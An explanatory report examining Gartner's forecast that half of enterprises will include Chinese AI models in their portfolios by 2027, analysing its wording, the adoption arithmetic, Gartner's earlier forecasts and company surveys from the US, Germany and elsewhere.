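# Gartner's forecast that half of enterprises will use Chinese AI models by 2027

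## What Gartner forecast and what it left undefined

In September 2026, the research firm Gartner forecast that half of all enterprises worldwide will include Chinese large language and multimodal models in their AI portfolios by 2027, up from 5% in 2025. A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions and writes documents or code. ChatGPT runs on one. A multimodal model handles images, audio or video as well as text. A model counts as Chinese if its original developer is based in China, regardless of where the model runs. An AI portfolio is the set of AI models a company uses.

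The forecast counts companies, but most published figures on AI use measure tokens or money, because developers bill by the token. Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, each about three-quarters of an English word. If every enterprise sent 2% of its tokens to a Chinese model and the rest to American ones, Gartner's measure would be 100%, while the Chinese share of tokens would be 2%.

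### Who Gartner is, and how the forecast came out

Gartner, based in Stamford, Connecticut, describes itself as "a business and technology insights company" (Gartner, 2026). Its main product is research. Client organisations pay to read its analysts' reports and to consult the analysts. It also runs conferences. Many of its clients are heads of IT departments, who buy technology, but Gartner serves the sellers too. The agenda of one Gartner event in China is aimed at product chiefs at technology vendors and includes a session on answering buyers' worries about security, privacy and compliance. Gartner therefore has customers on both sides of the trade it is forecasting. It maintains that it produces its research without influence from third parties, and there is no sign that a Chinese vendor paid for this forecast.

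Gartner publishes a list of AI trends in China every year. Gartner's *2025年中国人工智能十大趋势* (2025) ("Top ten AI trends in China for 2025") came out in July 2025, and clients received Gartner's *2026年中国人工智能主要趋势* (2026) ("Main AI trends in China for 2026") on 18 August 2026. The public summary of the 2026 list names three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, as reshaping the global AI landscape, but it contains no figure for enterprises. Gartner's standard research notice appears below the summary and describes the contents as opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact".

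The public announcement followed on 15 September. That afternoon, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng) (2026) published the list in *Gartner发布2026年中国AI十大趋势* ("Gartner publishes top ten AI trends in China for 2026"). The next day e-works, a Chinese site for manufacturers, published a much longer version, *Gartner 发布 2026 中国人工智能十大趋势*, with a paragraph on each trend. Neither article includes the forecast. It surfaced on 21 September in Li Jiaying's (2026) China Daily article *Gartner: Half of global enterprises to adopt Chinese AI models by 2027*, which reported that Gartner had presented it along with the ten trends. No public Gartner page with the forecast has turned up in English or Chinese.

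China Daily is a state newspaper owned by the publicity department of the Chinese Communist Party, and it writes largely for foreign readers. Its obvious interest in good news about Chinese technology is a poor reason to suspect that it made the forecast up. The article names a Gartner analyst and includes a caution from her that a propagandist would have cut, and the forecast fits advice that Gartner was already giving. In a June report for Gartner clients, *CIO要务:利用中国的AI模型获取竞争优势* ("CIO priority: use China's AI models to gain competitive advantage"), Chen and Sun (2026) urged chief information officers around the world to treat Chinese vendors as a reliable and cost-effective alternative.

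This report has only a newspaper's account of the forecast, and Li paraphrases Gartner there, so the exact wording is uncertain. Her headline uses the verb "adopt" for what enterprises will do with Chinese models, while her first sentence uses "include" and refers to their AI portfolios. Adopting a model suggests that a company has come to rely on it, whereas a company could include one by adding it to a list of permitted tools, even if nobody uses it. "Include" is probably closer to Gartner's own wording, since "AI portfolios" sounds more like an analyst's phrase than a reporter's, but this is a guess.

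### The reasons Gartner gave

Fay Fei, the Gartner director analyst in the article, gives cost as her first reason. She says Chinese developers have concentrated on cost efficiency and engineering optimisation, which means getting more out of a given amount of computing, and that this has made their models a foundation on which developers elsewhere build. *China's AI boom triggers global tech realignment*, a Hong Kong newspaper column by Fong, puts the average cost per task at $0.06 for DeepSeek and $2.34 for Claude, the American developer Anthropic's model, which is 39 times as much.

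Her second reason is openness. A trained model contains billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish these numbers so that others can download, run and modify the model under a licence, while owners of closed models keep them private and sell access. Fei argued that open models let businesses adapt a model to their needs, choose where to run it, and have more control over costs and data handling. "This is lowering deployment barriers for developers and enterprises worldwide," she told Li. She added that outside developers working on the same open models speed up experimentation, and that China's large home market also helps because rapid use across many kinds of business gives developers feedback.

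Gartner makes another argument, absent from Fei's quoted remarks, that may fit the forecast best. In the long version of the announcement at e-works, under a trend called "model stack resilience", it argues that American export controls and sudden restrictions on access to leading models have exposed the danger of depending on any one supplier, which could cut a company off without warning. That passage concerns companies in China. Chen and Sun applied the same idea to the rest of the world, arguing that companies should keep a variety of models to protect against lock-in and supply interruptions. A company that follows this advice adds a Chinese model and keeps its American ones. It would count in full towards Gartner's 50% even though it would hardly change the token counts.

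Low prices and open weights are good reasons to expect the share of companies to rise, but they would support a forecast of 15% or 30% equally well. In its published account, Gartner doesn't explain how it got from these reasons to its figure.

Fei also warned that the industry is still moving from proof of concept (a small trial to see whether something works) to deployment at scale, and that a strong model does not guarantee reliable business results. "Model capabilities emerge suddenly with version releases," she said, whereas commercial value has to grow gradually through deployment. In a Gartner survey, only 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach. Computer Weekly's *Gartner warns AI model advantage is shrinking* (June 2026) reported that Gartner advised IT leaders to work on data quality, staff skills and business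 processes, and to stop chasing the newest model, because the abilities of the leading models are converging.

The warning is consistent with the forecast, because a company can include a model without getting anything useful out of it. The forecast could therefore come true even if Chinese models did very little of the world's office work. Convergence may even make the forecast more likely to come true, because price matters more in choosing between the leading models if they are nearly interchangeable.

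### The developers and their models

Four Chinese developers come up constantly in this subject, each with a family of models that it renews every few months.

DeepSeek, a start-up from Hangzhou, is the best-known Chinese AI developer abroad. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), R1's ability and efficiency shocked investors so badly that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes DeepSeek as now partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, and reports that it intends to keep its weights open.

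Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. It began developing them long before DeepSeek became famous, and Stanford HAI describes them as widely used by developers around the world. Moonshot AI, a start-up backed partly by Alibaba, makes Kimi. Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, makes GLM. In November 2025 IDC (2025), a competitor of Gartner's, compared these four developers' open models for writing software with Anthropic's Claude series. It judged them close to Claude or better, at between a third and a half of the cost. Fong's estimate of the saving is much larger, which is a reason to be cautious about any single price comparison.

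Other Chinese companies matter too. Baidu long kept its models closed but has begun to release the weights of some of its main ones. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the image generator Seedream.

Gartner's wording covers multimodal models as well as language models, so image generators are relevant. IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026), a blog post from an engineers' society, lists several Chinese examples. Alibaba's Qwen-Image is free to use and renders people, landscapes and lettering. Zhipu trained its GLM-Image on Chinese chips, and a Kimi model released in January 2026 accepts text, pictures and video together. On a plain reading, a retailer whose marketing department makes product pictures with Qwen-Image already counts toward Gartner's 50%, even if every other department uses ChatGPT.

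### Four routes into a company

A company can get access to a Chinese model in four ways. They differ in where the company's data goes and in whether outsiders could know about the use, which matters for any attempt to check the forecast.

The most direct route is the developer's own API, a paid connection through which a company's software sends requests to a model that someone else runs. The company opens an account with a developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot and pays by the token. Chen and Sun note that Chinese vendors increasingly sell to enterprises worldwide this way, and they have a strong motive to do so. According to Asia Society, Chinese customers pay little for text models, so a growing share of the developers' revenue comes from abroad. Everything in the request, including any attached document, travels to servers that the Chinese developer controls, which may be in China or,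 with some developers, in another country.

Because the weights are open, companies can also use Chinese models through a cloud host outside China. Amazon and Microsoft, among others, run copies of these models in their own data centres and sell access to them. The data goes to the host, under the host's contract, and the Chinese developer does not receive it. Gartner expects this business to grow. Gartner analyst Arunasree Cheparthi told Channel Dive that the surge of Chinese open models such as Kimi K2.5 will strengthen companies' demand for AI platforms, the services on which they run and manage models. Gartner projects that worldwide spending on models and platforms will rise from $39 billion in 2025 to $64 billion in 2026.

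Some companies reach a developer or a cloud host through a gateway, a service such as OpenRouter or Vercel AI Gateway that passes customers' requests on to many models. The data passes through the gateway to whoever runs the chosen model. Two customers who pick the same Kimi model on the same gateway may therefore send their data to different countries, depending on which host handles the request. Gateways publish some of the best records of which models people use, though their customers are not a representative group and include many software developers.

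A company can also download the weights and run the model on its own servers. Its data can then stay on those servers, which is the control Fei had in mind, but the company has to provide the chips and staff. This use is hard to detect from outside because the developer sends no bill, no gateway counts the tokens, and download counts don't show which company took the file or whether it ever ran the model.

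The last route is embedded use, where the model is part of a product the company buys, such as a customer service tool or a programming assistant. This is potentially the largest of the four routes. According to the agenda of Gartner's event for vendors, almost all technology vendors are adding AI assistants, agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) and similar features to their products. The data goes first to the product's supplier and then may go to a Chinese developer, to a cloud host or no further, depending on how the supplier runs the model. The buyer sometimes doesn't know which model the product uses, so a bank could forbid its staff to use DeepSeek and still have a Chinese model answering its customers.

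### What the wording leaves open

Whether half of enterprises will use Chinese models depends heavily on what counts as an enterprise. The word can include ten-person workshops or only corporations with thousands of staff, and Gartner has not said publicly which companies it counted. Large companies are more likely to use a Chinese model simply because more people in them choose tools. Suppose that each team in a company picks its own models and has a 5% chance of picking a Chinese one. The chance that a company uses a Chinese model is then 5% if it has one team, and 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%, if it has 14. Real teams do not choose independently, especially where an IT department approves the list, so this calculation overstates the effect of size. Still, the same habits could produce a low figure among small firms and a high one among large firms.

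"Worldwide" is also unclear. It should include mainland China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services and companies rely mainly on domestic models. If Gartner counted those companies, 5% looks strangely low for 2025, unless it defined use strictly. If Gartner left them out, the forecast covers only companies outside China, which makes it much bolder.

Gartner's public wording also does not define how much use puts a model in a portfolio. A company might have approved a model without using it, tried it for a month, or built a product on it. The choice of which cases to count could easily move the result by tens of percentage points. Only 22% of organisations in Gartner's own survey were past the stage of scattered projects, so a count that included trials would be far higher than one limited to established use.

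Embedded use is even harder to measure, because companies cannot report use they do not know about. About 11% of the organisations in that Gartner survey had no idea what their function, such as finance or marketing, had spent on AI in 2025. They probably could not name the models inside their suppliers' software either. If embedded use counts, the true share of companies with a Chinese model may be well above what any survey could find, and may already have been in 2025.

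The public wording also does not define what makes a model Chinese. Companies often use derivative models, which are existing models that someone has trained further or altered. A legal model built on Kimi K3, for example, has weights that originated in China, but an American firm may have finished it and may sell it under an American name. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, makes classification even harder. In 2025 DeepSeek used the outputs of R1 to train versions of Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. People could reasonably classify the resulting models as American or Chinese.

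"By 2027" could mean by the start of 2027, about fifteen weeks after the announcement of 15 September 2026, or by the end of that year, about fifteen months after it. The end of the year is the more sensible reading, since hardly anyone would forecast such a large increase within fifteen weeks, but China Daily's account does not specify.

The 5% figure for 2025 is the only part of the forecast that describes the past. Gartner could have taken it from a survey, from conversations with clients or from an analyst's estimate. The article mentions a survey in which 16% of respondents had built AI agents into their products or services, but it does not identify the respondents or connect them with the 5%. The figure is probably an estimate, because it is round and because Gartner's forecast about countries and regional platforms also starts from 5%. Analysts who regularly talk to IT departments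 may well make a decent estimate. But without a published method, nobody outside Gartner can repeat the measurement at the end of 2027, and a count made by another method, whether it came out at 30% or 60%, could not show how far the share had moved.

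## The forecast's arithmetic and Gartner's earlier forecasts

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Few companies adopt them at first, adoption grows fastest around the halfway mark, and growth slows when only reluctant companies remain. The simplest such curve is the logistic curve, on which the odds of adoption grow by the same factor every year. The odds are the share of companies that have the technology, p, divided by the share that don't, or p / (1 − p). Odds make it possible to compare Gartner's forecast with the spread of other technologies that started from different levels of adoption.

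### How fast the share would have to grow

At 5%, five companies have a Chinese model for every 95 that don't, so the odds are 5/95, or 1/19. At 50% the odds are 1, so they have to grow 19-fold in two years, or by a factor of √19 (about 4.36) each year at a steady rate. After one year the odds would be 4.36/19, or 0.229, and the share would be 0.229/1.229, or about 19%.

If the 5% describes the end of 2025 and the 50% the end of 2027, and the odds grow by the same factor each year, about 19% of enterprises should have a Chinese model at the end of 2026. The share would rise by 14 percentage points in the first year and 31 in the second. A good survey that found 20% at the end of 2026 would therefore be in line with the forecast, even though 20% is far from half. A result of 10% would count against the forecast, because the odds would have to grow ninefold in 2027.

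These figures depend on the starting date. If the 5% is an average for 2025, it describes the middle of that year, which leaves two and a half years until the end of 2027. The odds then need to grow only 3.2-fold a year, and the share at the end of 2026 should be nearer 24%. Adoption can also jump. If a large software supplier switched its product to a Chinese model, thousands of customers would start using one on the same day.

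AI in general has spread much more slowly than this among American businesses. The US Census Bureau regularly asks them whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), so the odds grew about 1.7-fold a year. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, and the measured share jumped. On the new wording, it rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The odds again grew about 1.7-fold a year.

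AI agents have spread faster. Huxiu's *2027年AI趋势转向结果* (2026) ("AI trends for 2027 turn to results"), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that only 17% of organisations in Gartner's 2026 survey of chief information officers had deployed agents. Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026) puts the figure at 37% in the next edition of the survey, with another 34% planning to deploy them within 12 months. If the two editions are comparable, the odds that an organisation had deployed agents grew 2.9-fold in about a year. If all the planned deployments went ahead, the odds would grow about 4.2-fold in the following year, close to the pace Chinese models need to sustain for two years.

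A pace of adoption that would be extraordinary for agents is less so for Chinese models, though, because a model can be much easier to add. A company has to connect an agent to its own systems and decide what the agent may do. A company that already uses a gateway or a cloud host may only have to change a setting to add a Chinese model.

### What happens if Chinese companies count

Counting companies in mainland China would make Gartner's target easier to reach. Suppose that they make up a share c of all the companies Gartner counts, and that every one of them uses a Chinese model. The share x of the other companies that would need one then follows from

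c + (1 − c)x = 0.5, so x = (0.5 − c) / (1 − c).

If c is 20%, x is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If c is 10%, x is about 44%, and if c is 30%, x is about 29%.

The right value of c depends on whether it measures China's share of firms or of spending. *Gartner's $239B AI forecast*, a Software Strategies Blog post that draws on Gartner's paid reports, puts 2025 spending on AI models and platforms at $4.1 billion in Gartner's China region, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan. That is slightly more than 10% of the $39 billion spent worldwide. China's share of firms is probably larger, since it has a great many small ones.

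If Chinese companies were 20% of the count and all of them used Chinese models in 2025, the worldwide share that year was at least 20%, well above the forecast's 5% baseline. For the share to have been 5%, no more than a quarter of Chinese companies could have used a Chinese model, even if no companies elsewhere did.

A quarter is possible on some definitions. If Gartner counted businesses of every size, many of the Chinese ones would have had no AI at all, like most American businesses at the time. A strict definition of use would also produce a low figure. Gartner (2026) found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI, even in a sample that excluded those with less than $50 million in annual revenue. If the same held for Chinese companies, and they made up 20% of the count, they would contribute 4.4 of the 5 percentage points.

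But either definition makes the 50% target very hard to reach, because far fewer than half of companies would qualify even if AI from any country counted. The target becomes reachable if Gartner counts larger companies and accepts light use. Nearly every Chinese company in the count would then have qualified already in 2025, so Chinese companies would have to be a very small share of the count for the total to be 5%. If 88% of them qualified, they could make up at most 5.7% of the count.

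The most consistent reading is therefore that Gartner counted mainly larger companies outside China. If so, Chinese companies add almost nothing to the total, and close to half of all companies elsewhere would have to use a Chinese model for the forecast to come true. It's also possible that Gartner's analysts never did this arithmetic and used 5% to mean "very few".

### The limit set by AI use in general

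Companies that use no AI cannot use a Chinese model, so if only 60% of companies use AI, five in six of those would need to use a Chinese model for the total to reach 50%. Estimates of general AI use range from about a quarter of companies to nearly nine in ten, so the size of this effect depends on which estimate is used.

The Census Bureau's survey is the broadest. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a panel of 1.2 million. Most American businesses are small, so small firms dominate the overall figure. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 for each size of firm. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share was 33.5% for firms with 100 to 249 employees and 27.9% for those with 50 to 99. Size makes little difference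 among firms with fewer than 50 employees. The share was between 21% and 24% in all four of those groups, and slightly higher for firms with one to four employees than for those with five to nine.

Surveys of managers give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI, with higher rates among younger and more productive firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. Of these, 89% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, compared with 88% a year earlier.

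The McKinsey figure is so high partly because large companies are overrepresented in the survey. Thirty-six percent of respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, a far higher share than among businesses generally. McKinsey weights the results by each country's contribution to world GDP, but this doesn't correct for company size. Respondents at the billion-dollar organisations were more likely to say they were scaling AI across the enterprise (54 percent, compared with a third at smaller ones).

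*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites another measure, an index from the corporate card company Ramp. The index counts an American business as an AI user if it paid for an AI product or service during the month. In September 2026, 55.9% of businesses qualified. The index misses companies that use only free tools, and would also miss a company that runs downloaded weights on servers it already owns.

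The last column of the table divides 50% by each estimate. The result is the share of AI-using companies that would have to use a Chinese model for the forecast to come true, if the estimate held for Gartner's enterprises and stayed the same until the end of 2027.

| Companies covered | Share using any AI | Share of AI users that would need a Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses of all sizes | 24.6% | Impossible |
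| US businesses with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | Impossible |
| US businesses in Ramp's payment data | 55.9% | 89% |
| Firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia | 69% | 72% |
| Organisations in McKinsey's survey | 89% | 56% |

If the odds that a business uses AI keep rising at the recent rate, about 38% of all American businesses will use it at the end of 2027, and roughly 60% of those with at least 250 employees. American businesses as a whole still couldn't meet the forecast, because fewer than half would use any AI. Among the large ones, about four in five AI users would need to have a Chinese model. AI use might be higher in other countries, but a worldwide count that included every small firm seems unlikely to reach 50%.

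Gartner probably means larger organisations, since they are its customers and the ones it surveys. The McKinsey figure is the better guide for them. By that figure, the forecast would come true if slightly more than half of the organisations that use AI used Chinese models, so the level of general AI use is only a mild constraint.

The Census series may become harder to use just when people want to check the forecast. Since 19 October 2026, the Bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term used to be artificial intelligence. It changed the wording because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary. Willison hopes the new wording won't confuse businesses, but it could change their answers, and the 2025 rewording has already caused one break in the series.

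### The forecast of October 2023

Gartner has made a very similar forecast before. In October 2023, Gartner (2023) predicted that by 2026 more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI APIs or models, or deployed applications with generative AI in production, up from less than 5% in 2023. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, includes all the models discussed here. The odds at 80% are 4, or 76 times the odds at 5%. To rise that much in three years, the odds must grow about 4.2-fold a year, almost the same as the 4.4-fold required by the forecast for Chinese models.

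The forecast is now due, and whether it came true also depends on which companies count. McKinsey's 89% is above the target but covers every kind of AI. On chatbots alone, 47% of McKinsey's respondents said that their organisations were scaling them across the enterprise, which is a much stricter test than having used one. The 69% that Yotzov and colleagues found early in 2026 is below the target, and the Census figures are far below it.

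However, Gartner counted any enterprise that "will have used" a model, so a single trial in 2024 was enough, even if the company gave up afterwards. By that standard, the forecast was probably right for large organisations, but it was wrong for businesses in general. It would also have been wrong if Gartner had required AI to be in use across several business units.

The starting figure of "less than 5%" looks worse than the target. Gartner surveyed 644 people at organisations in the United States, Germany and Britain in the last quarter of 2023, the same quarter in which it published the forecast. Gartner (2024) reported the following May that 29% said they had deployed generative AI and were using it. Some of the gap could come from the choice of countries, or from a baseline that described the start of 2023, but it is still very large for two figures from one firm. Starting from 29%, the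 odds had to grow only about 2.1-fold a year to reach 80%, half the pace that Gartner's baseline implied.

Gartner's 2023 forecast may have been roughly right about where adoption would end up partly because companies were much further along than Gartner thought. The same could be true of its forecast about Chinese models. If 15% of enterprises already had a Chinese model in 2025, the yearly growth in odds needed to reach half by the end of 2027 would fall from 4.4-fold to 2.4-fold, which is slower than the recent spread of agents.

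Generative AI also had an advantage that Chinese models may lack. Many companies got it because suppliers added it to software they already used. In Gartner's 2023 survey, such added features, like Microsoft's Copilot, were the most common way of using generative AI. Almost every supplier was adding some kind of generative AI in 2023, but Chinese models could spread this way only if suppliers choose them over American ones.

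Press coverage of the 2023 forecast changed its wording. Campus Technology's *Majority of Enterprises will Deploy AI Apps or APIs in Production Environments* changed "less than 5%" to "just 5%" and "more than 80%" to 80%. It also applied the phrase "in production environments" to APIs as well as applications, which made the forecast stricter than Gartner's original. Similar small changes in China Daily's paraphrase could matter just as much.

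### A forecast that slipped, and one that missed by little

In July 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 more than half of the generative AI models used by enterprises would be domain-specific, up from 1% in 2024. Domain-specific models are trained or adapted for a particular industry or business function, such as law or customer service. That forecast implied even faster growth, with the odds of a model being domain-specific rising about 4.6-fold a year.

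Two later accounts say Gartner predicted the same majority by 2028. One is Huxiu's article of October 2026, and the other is *Domain-Specific Language Models*, a page on a website that grades Gartner's predictions. Gartner seems to have postponed the deadline by a year, but both accounts are second-hand and neither mentions a change. The website says it is too early to score the prediction and notes that most enterprises still rely on general-purpose models.

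Suppose the forecast about Chinese models came true a year late, with half of enterprises using one at the end of 2028. If adoption followed a logistic path, the share at the end of 2027 would be about 27%. Gartner would have been right that adoption would grow, but its forecast would have been nearly twice the actual share.

Gartner's spending forecasts are easier to check, because it publishes new figures for the same markets every year. In July 2025 it expected customers to spend $14.2 billion on generative AI models that year. The 2025 figures in Gartner (2026), published a year later, add up to $13.0 billion, so the forecast was about 9% too high. That is a respectable result in a market that was more than doubling, though half the year was over when Gartner made the forecast. Gartner overestimated spending on general-purpose foundation models by 14%, but spending on specialised models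 was 38% higher than it expected, so the errors partly cancelled out. Some of the difference may come from changes in how Gartner defines the categories.

Gartner's estimates for a year can change a lot after the year has ended. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner's update for the second quarter of 2026 cut its estimate of 2025 spending on foundation models by $2.7 billion, almost a fifth of the earlier estimate, which must have been about $14.1 billion. The 5% estimate for the share of enterprises with a Chinese model in 2025 is probably even more uncertain, because there is much less evidence of which models enterprises have than of spending, which is recorded in invoices and company accounts.

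These few cases suggest that Gartner has been good at predicting the direction of change, decent at forecasting spending a few months ahead, and less reliable about starting points and dates. They don't establish a hit rate, because a fair one would require someone outside Gartner to score all of its dated forecasts, including the forgotten ones.

Gartner's other forecasts for 2027 also don't provide independent support. In April 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose ones. This forecast, like those about domain-specific models and Chinese models, depends partly on companies moving from a few large closed models to cheaper ones that they can adapt. If companies stay with the large closed models because these keep improving, all three forecasts could fail.

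### Regional platforms and lost revenue

Another Gartner forecast seems at first to contradict the one about Chinese models. In January 2026, Gartner predicted that 35% of countries would be locked into region-specific AI platforms by 2027, up from 5%. It expects governments to favour systems that fit local laws, languages and values. It also expects countries that build their own systems to spend at least 1% of GDP on AI infrastructure by 2029. A country that commits to a domestic platform might leave its companies little room to use Chinese models.

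How much the two forecasts conflict depends on which countries are locked in. Thirty-five percent of countries is nearly 70, but many countries are small and have few large companies. If the locked-in countries had 10% of the world's enterprises and none of those could use a Chinese model, 56% of the remaining enterprises would have to use one for the total to reach half. If they had 35%, the figure would be 77%, and the two forecasts would be very hard to reconcile.

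That calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because a regional platform can run on a Chinese model. A government that wants control over its AI but can't afford to train a leading model from scratch could take an open-weight Chinese model and train it further on local data. Gartner analyst Gaurav Gupta describes these countries as looking for "alternatives to the closed U.S. model", which gives Chinese developers an opportunity. Gartner also advises against depending on one supplier, so a company could have a Chinese model even in a country with its own preferred platform.

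Gartner's revenue forecasts relate more directly to how much companies will use such models. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expects open or enterprise-controlled models to handle 30% of companies' routine, high-volume AI work by 2030, up from 5% in 2025. The switch to open weights, together with companies running more models themselves, would reduce revenue from generative AI models by $25 billion in 2030. Gartner expects that revenue to be $139.2 billion. If this total already accounts for the reduction, revenue would otherwise have been about $164 billion, and the reduction would be 15% of that.

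These numbers are compatible with half of enterprises having a Chinese model in 2027, but Chinese models would do only a small part of the work. If the share of routine work handled by open and enterprise-controlled models rises from 5% to 30% on a logistic path, it would be about 11% at the end of 2027. If half of enterprises accounted for all of that 11%, and had as much routine work as the other half, they would use open and enterprise-controlled models for about 22% of their routine work. Some of that work would go to American or European models. Use of Chinese developers' own APIs could add to the Chinese total.

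Gartner also expects spending on models to become more concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 63% of enterprise spending on models in 2025, and Gartner expects the top two suppliers to take 85% of foundation model revenue in North America and Asia/Pacific by 2030. This forecast is compatible with the one about Chinese models, because a company could spend nearly all its model budget with two leading suppliers and still run a cheap Chinese model for simple jobs.

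Another of Gartner's expectations fits the forecast less easily. Gartner believes that companies disappointed with generative AI are now leaning towards leading models built into software they already buy. If the suppliers of that software stay with American models, many companies will have little reason to add a Chinese one themselves. But if suppliers switch to Chinese models to cut costs, companies' preference for built-in AI would help the forecast come true.

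## What company surveys show

The most direct check on Gartner's forecast would be a survey asking a large random sample of companies worldwide whether they use a Chinese model, but none has turned up. The published surveys each cover one country or one kind of company, and several measure something other than a share of companies, such as a share of AI work or people's willingness to try a model. In those that do count companies, the results range from 1% of AI-using companies in Germany for Alibaba's Qwen to 71% of one group of Indian technology companies for Chinese open-weight models in general.

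### American and multinational enterprises

The most quoted American figure comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Its report, *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), describes a survey of 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies that already use it. Menlo and an independent research firm ran the survey from 7 to 25 November 2025. Respondents gave the share of their company's AI workloads that ran on each model. To estimate how spending was divided, Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications and compared the results with public financial figures.

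Open models had 11% of this market, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese models made up about 10% of that 11%, or about 1% of the total. Quoting the 10% figure alone would therefore overstate their market share tenfold. Their share of the total had hardly changed during the year. Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*, a chart from mid-2025, already showed DeepSeek alone at 1%.

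That 1% is a share of work, and it could come from many companies or from very few. If a is the share of companies with a Chinese model, and w is the average part of their AI work that those companies give it, then for companies of equal size

a × w = 1%, so a = 1% / w.

If companies with a Chinese model used it for half of their AI work, 2% of companies had one. The estimate rises to 5%, Gartner's baseline for 2025, if they used it for a fifth of their work, and to 20% if they used it for a twentieth. A company that adds a cheap Chinese model for simple jobs and keeps its American ones would use the Chinese model for a small share of its work, so Menlo's result is consistent with a baseline well above 5%. The result also covers only production use through APIs, which excludes trials and probably many of the models that companies run on their own servers.

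Menlo does not appear to have published a 2026 edition yet. The last one came out on 9 December 2025, so a new one may be close. The 2025 figures predate Kimi K3, so they are of little use in judging how companies have responded to it.

Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, surveyed companies much closer to the ones Gartner probably has in mind. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), published in January, gives the results. The firm surveyed 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Each company had at least $500 million in annual revenue, and more than half had over 10,000 employees. OpenAI's models were in production at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%.

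The article on Andreessen Horowitz's survey doesn't mention any Chinese models. *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, from The Decoder, describes several of the survey's charts and doesn't mention any either. The first article doesn't include the questionnaire, so it is unclear whether Andreessen Horowitz asked about Chinese models, and the omission doesn't show that none of the companies use them.

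The published numbers imply that many of these companies used a model from outside the three leading American developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eighty-one percent used at least three model families in testing or production, and a little over 63% used Anthropic's, so at least 17% used three or more families without using Anthropic's. If a "family" means all the models of one developer, OpenAI and Google can account for only two of those families. At least one must have come from another developer, which could be Meta, Mistral or a Chinese company.

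Software companies use open models more. In the second quarter of 2026, the investment firm ICONIQ surveyed just over 300 executives at companies that build AI products, and published the results in its *2026 State of AI Report* (2026). According to SaaStr (2026), a site for software founders, 40% of the companies used open-source models, up from 37% in the previous edition. Neither account separates Chinese models from the rest. But Nolan (2026) notes in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese lab in almost every month of 2026. If half to three quarters of the companies using open models used a Chinese one, that would be 20% to 30% of all the companies surveyed. This is a guess, but it matters for embedded use because these companies sell their products to other companies.

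### Germany and Japan

The best-designed survey on the subject is German, and its result is bad for the forecast. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, had its research arm telephone a representative sample of 603 companies with at least 20 employees between early July and mid-August 2026. The interviewers asked which of a list of AI applications each company used, and accepted more than one answer. Bitkom's *KI aus China?* ("AI from China?", 2026) reports that among the companies that used AI, 2% used DeepSeek and 1% used Alibaba's Qwen. By comparison, 76% used ChatGPT, 35% Microsoft Copilot and 28% Gemini, all higher than a year before.

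At most 3% of AI-using companies therefore had either of the two Chinese products, and fewer if some had both. Earlier in 2026, Bitkom found that 41% of German companies with 20 or more employees used AI, so the two products had reached at most about 1.2% of all German companies of that size.

These percentages are based on few companies. If 41% of the 603 companies used AI, about 247 answered the question, and the 2% for DeepSeek represents about five of them. Bitkom warns against interpreting small differences at this level. But for a result of 3% in a sample of 247, the true figure is unlikely to be above 6%, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the low German result.

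The wording could distort the results more. "AI applications" suggests chatbots and assistants that staff open by name, so a manager whose IT department runs Qwen inside a document search tool might not think to mention it. Claude is a useful check, because only 3% of AI-using German companies named it, against 44% of the multinationals in Andreessen Horowitz's survey. Much of that gap must come from company size, but some probably comes from programming tools that run on Claude under another name. Bitkom's announcement also gives no figures for Kimi or GLM.

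Bitkom found that 8% of people in Germany who use AI use DeepSeek, four times the share among German companies that use AI. Some of these people may use it at work without telling anyone. In a Bitkom survey of 604 companies, reported in Euro Security's *Shadow AI increasingly popular among employees* (2025), 8% said that staff widely used private AI tools for work and 17% knew of isolated cases. Another 17% weren't sure but assumed it happened. Most of this private use is surely of ChatGPT, and an analyst might not count an employee's private account as part of a company's portfolio anyway.

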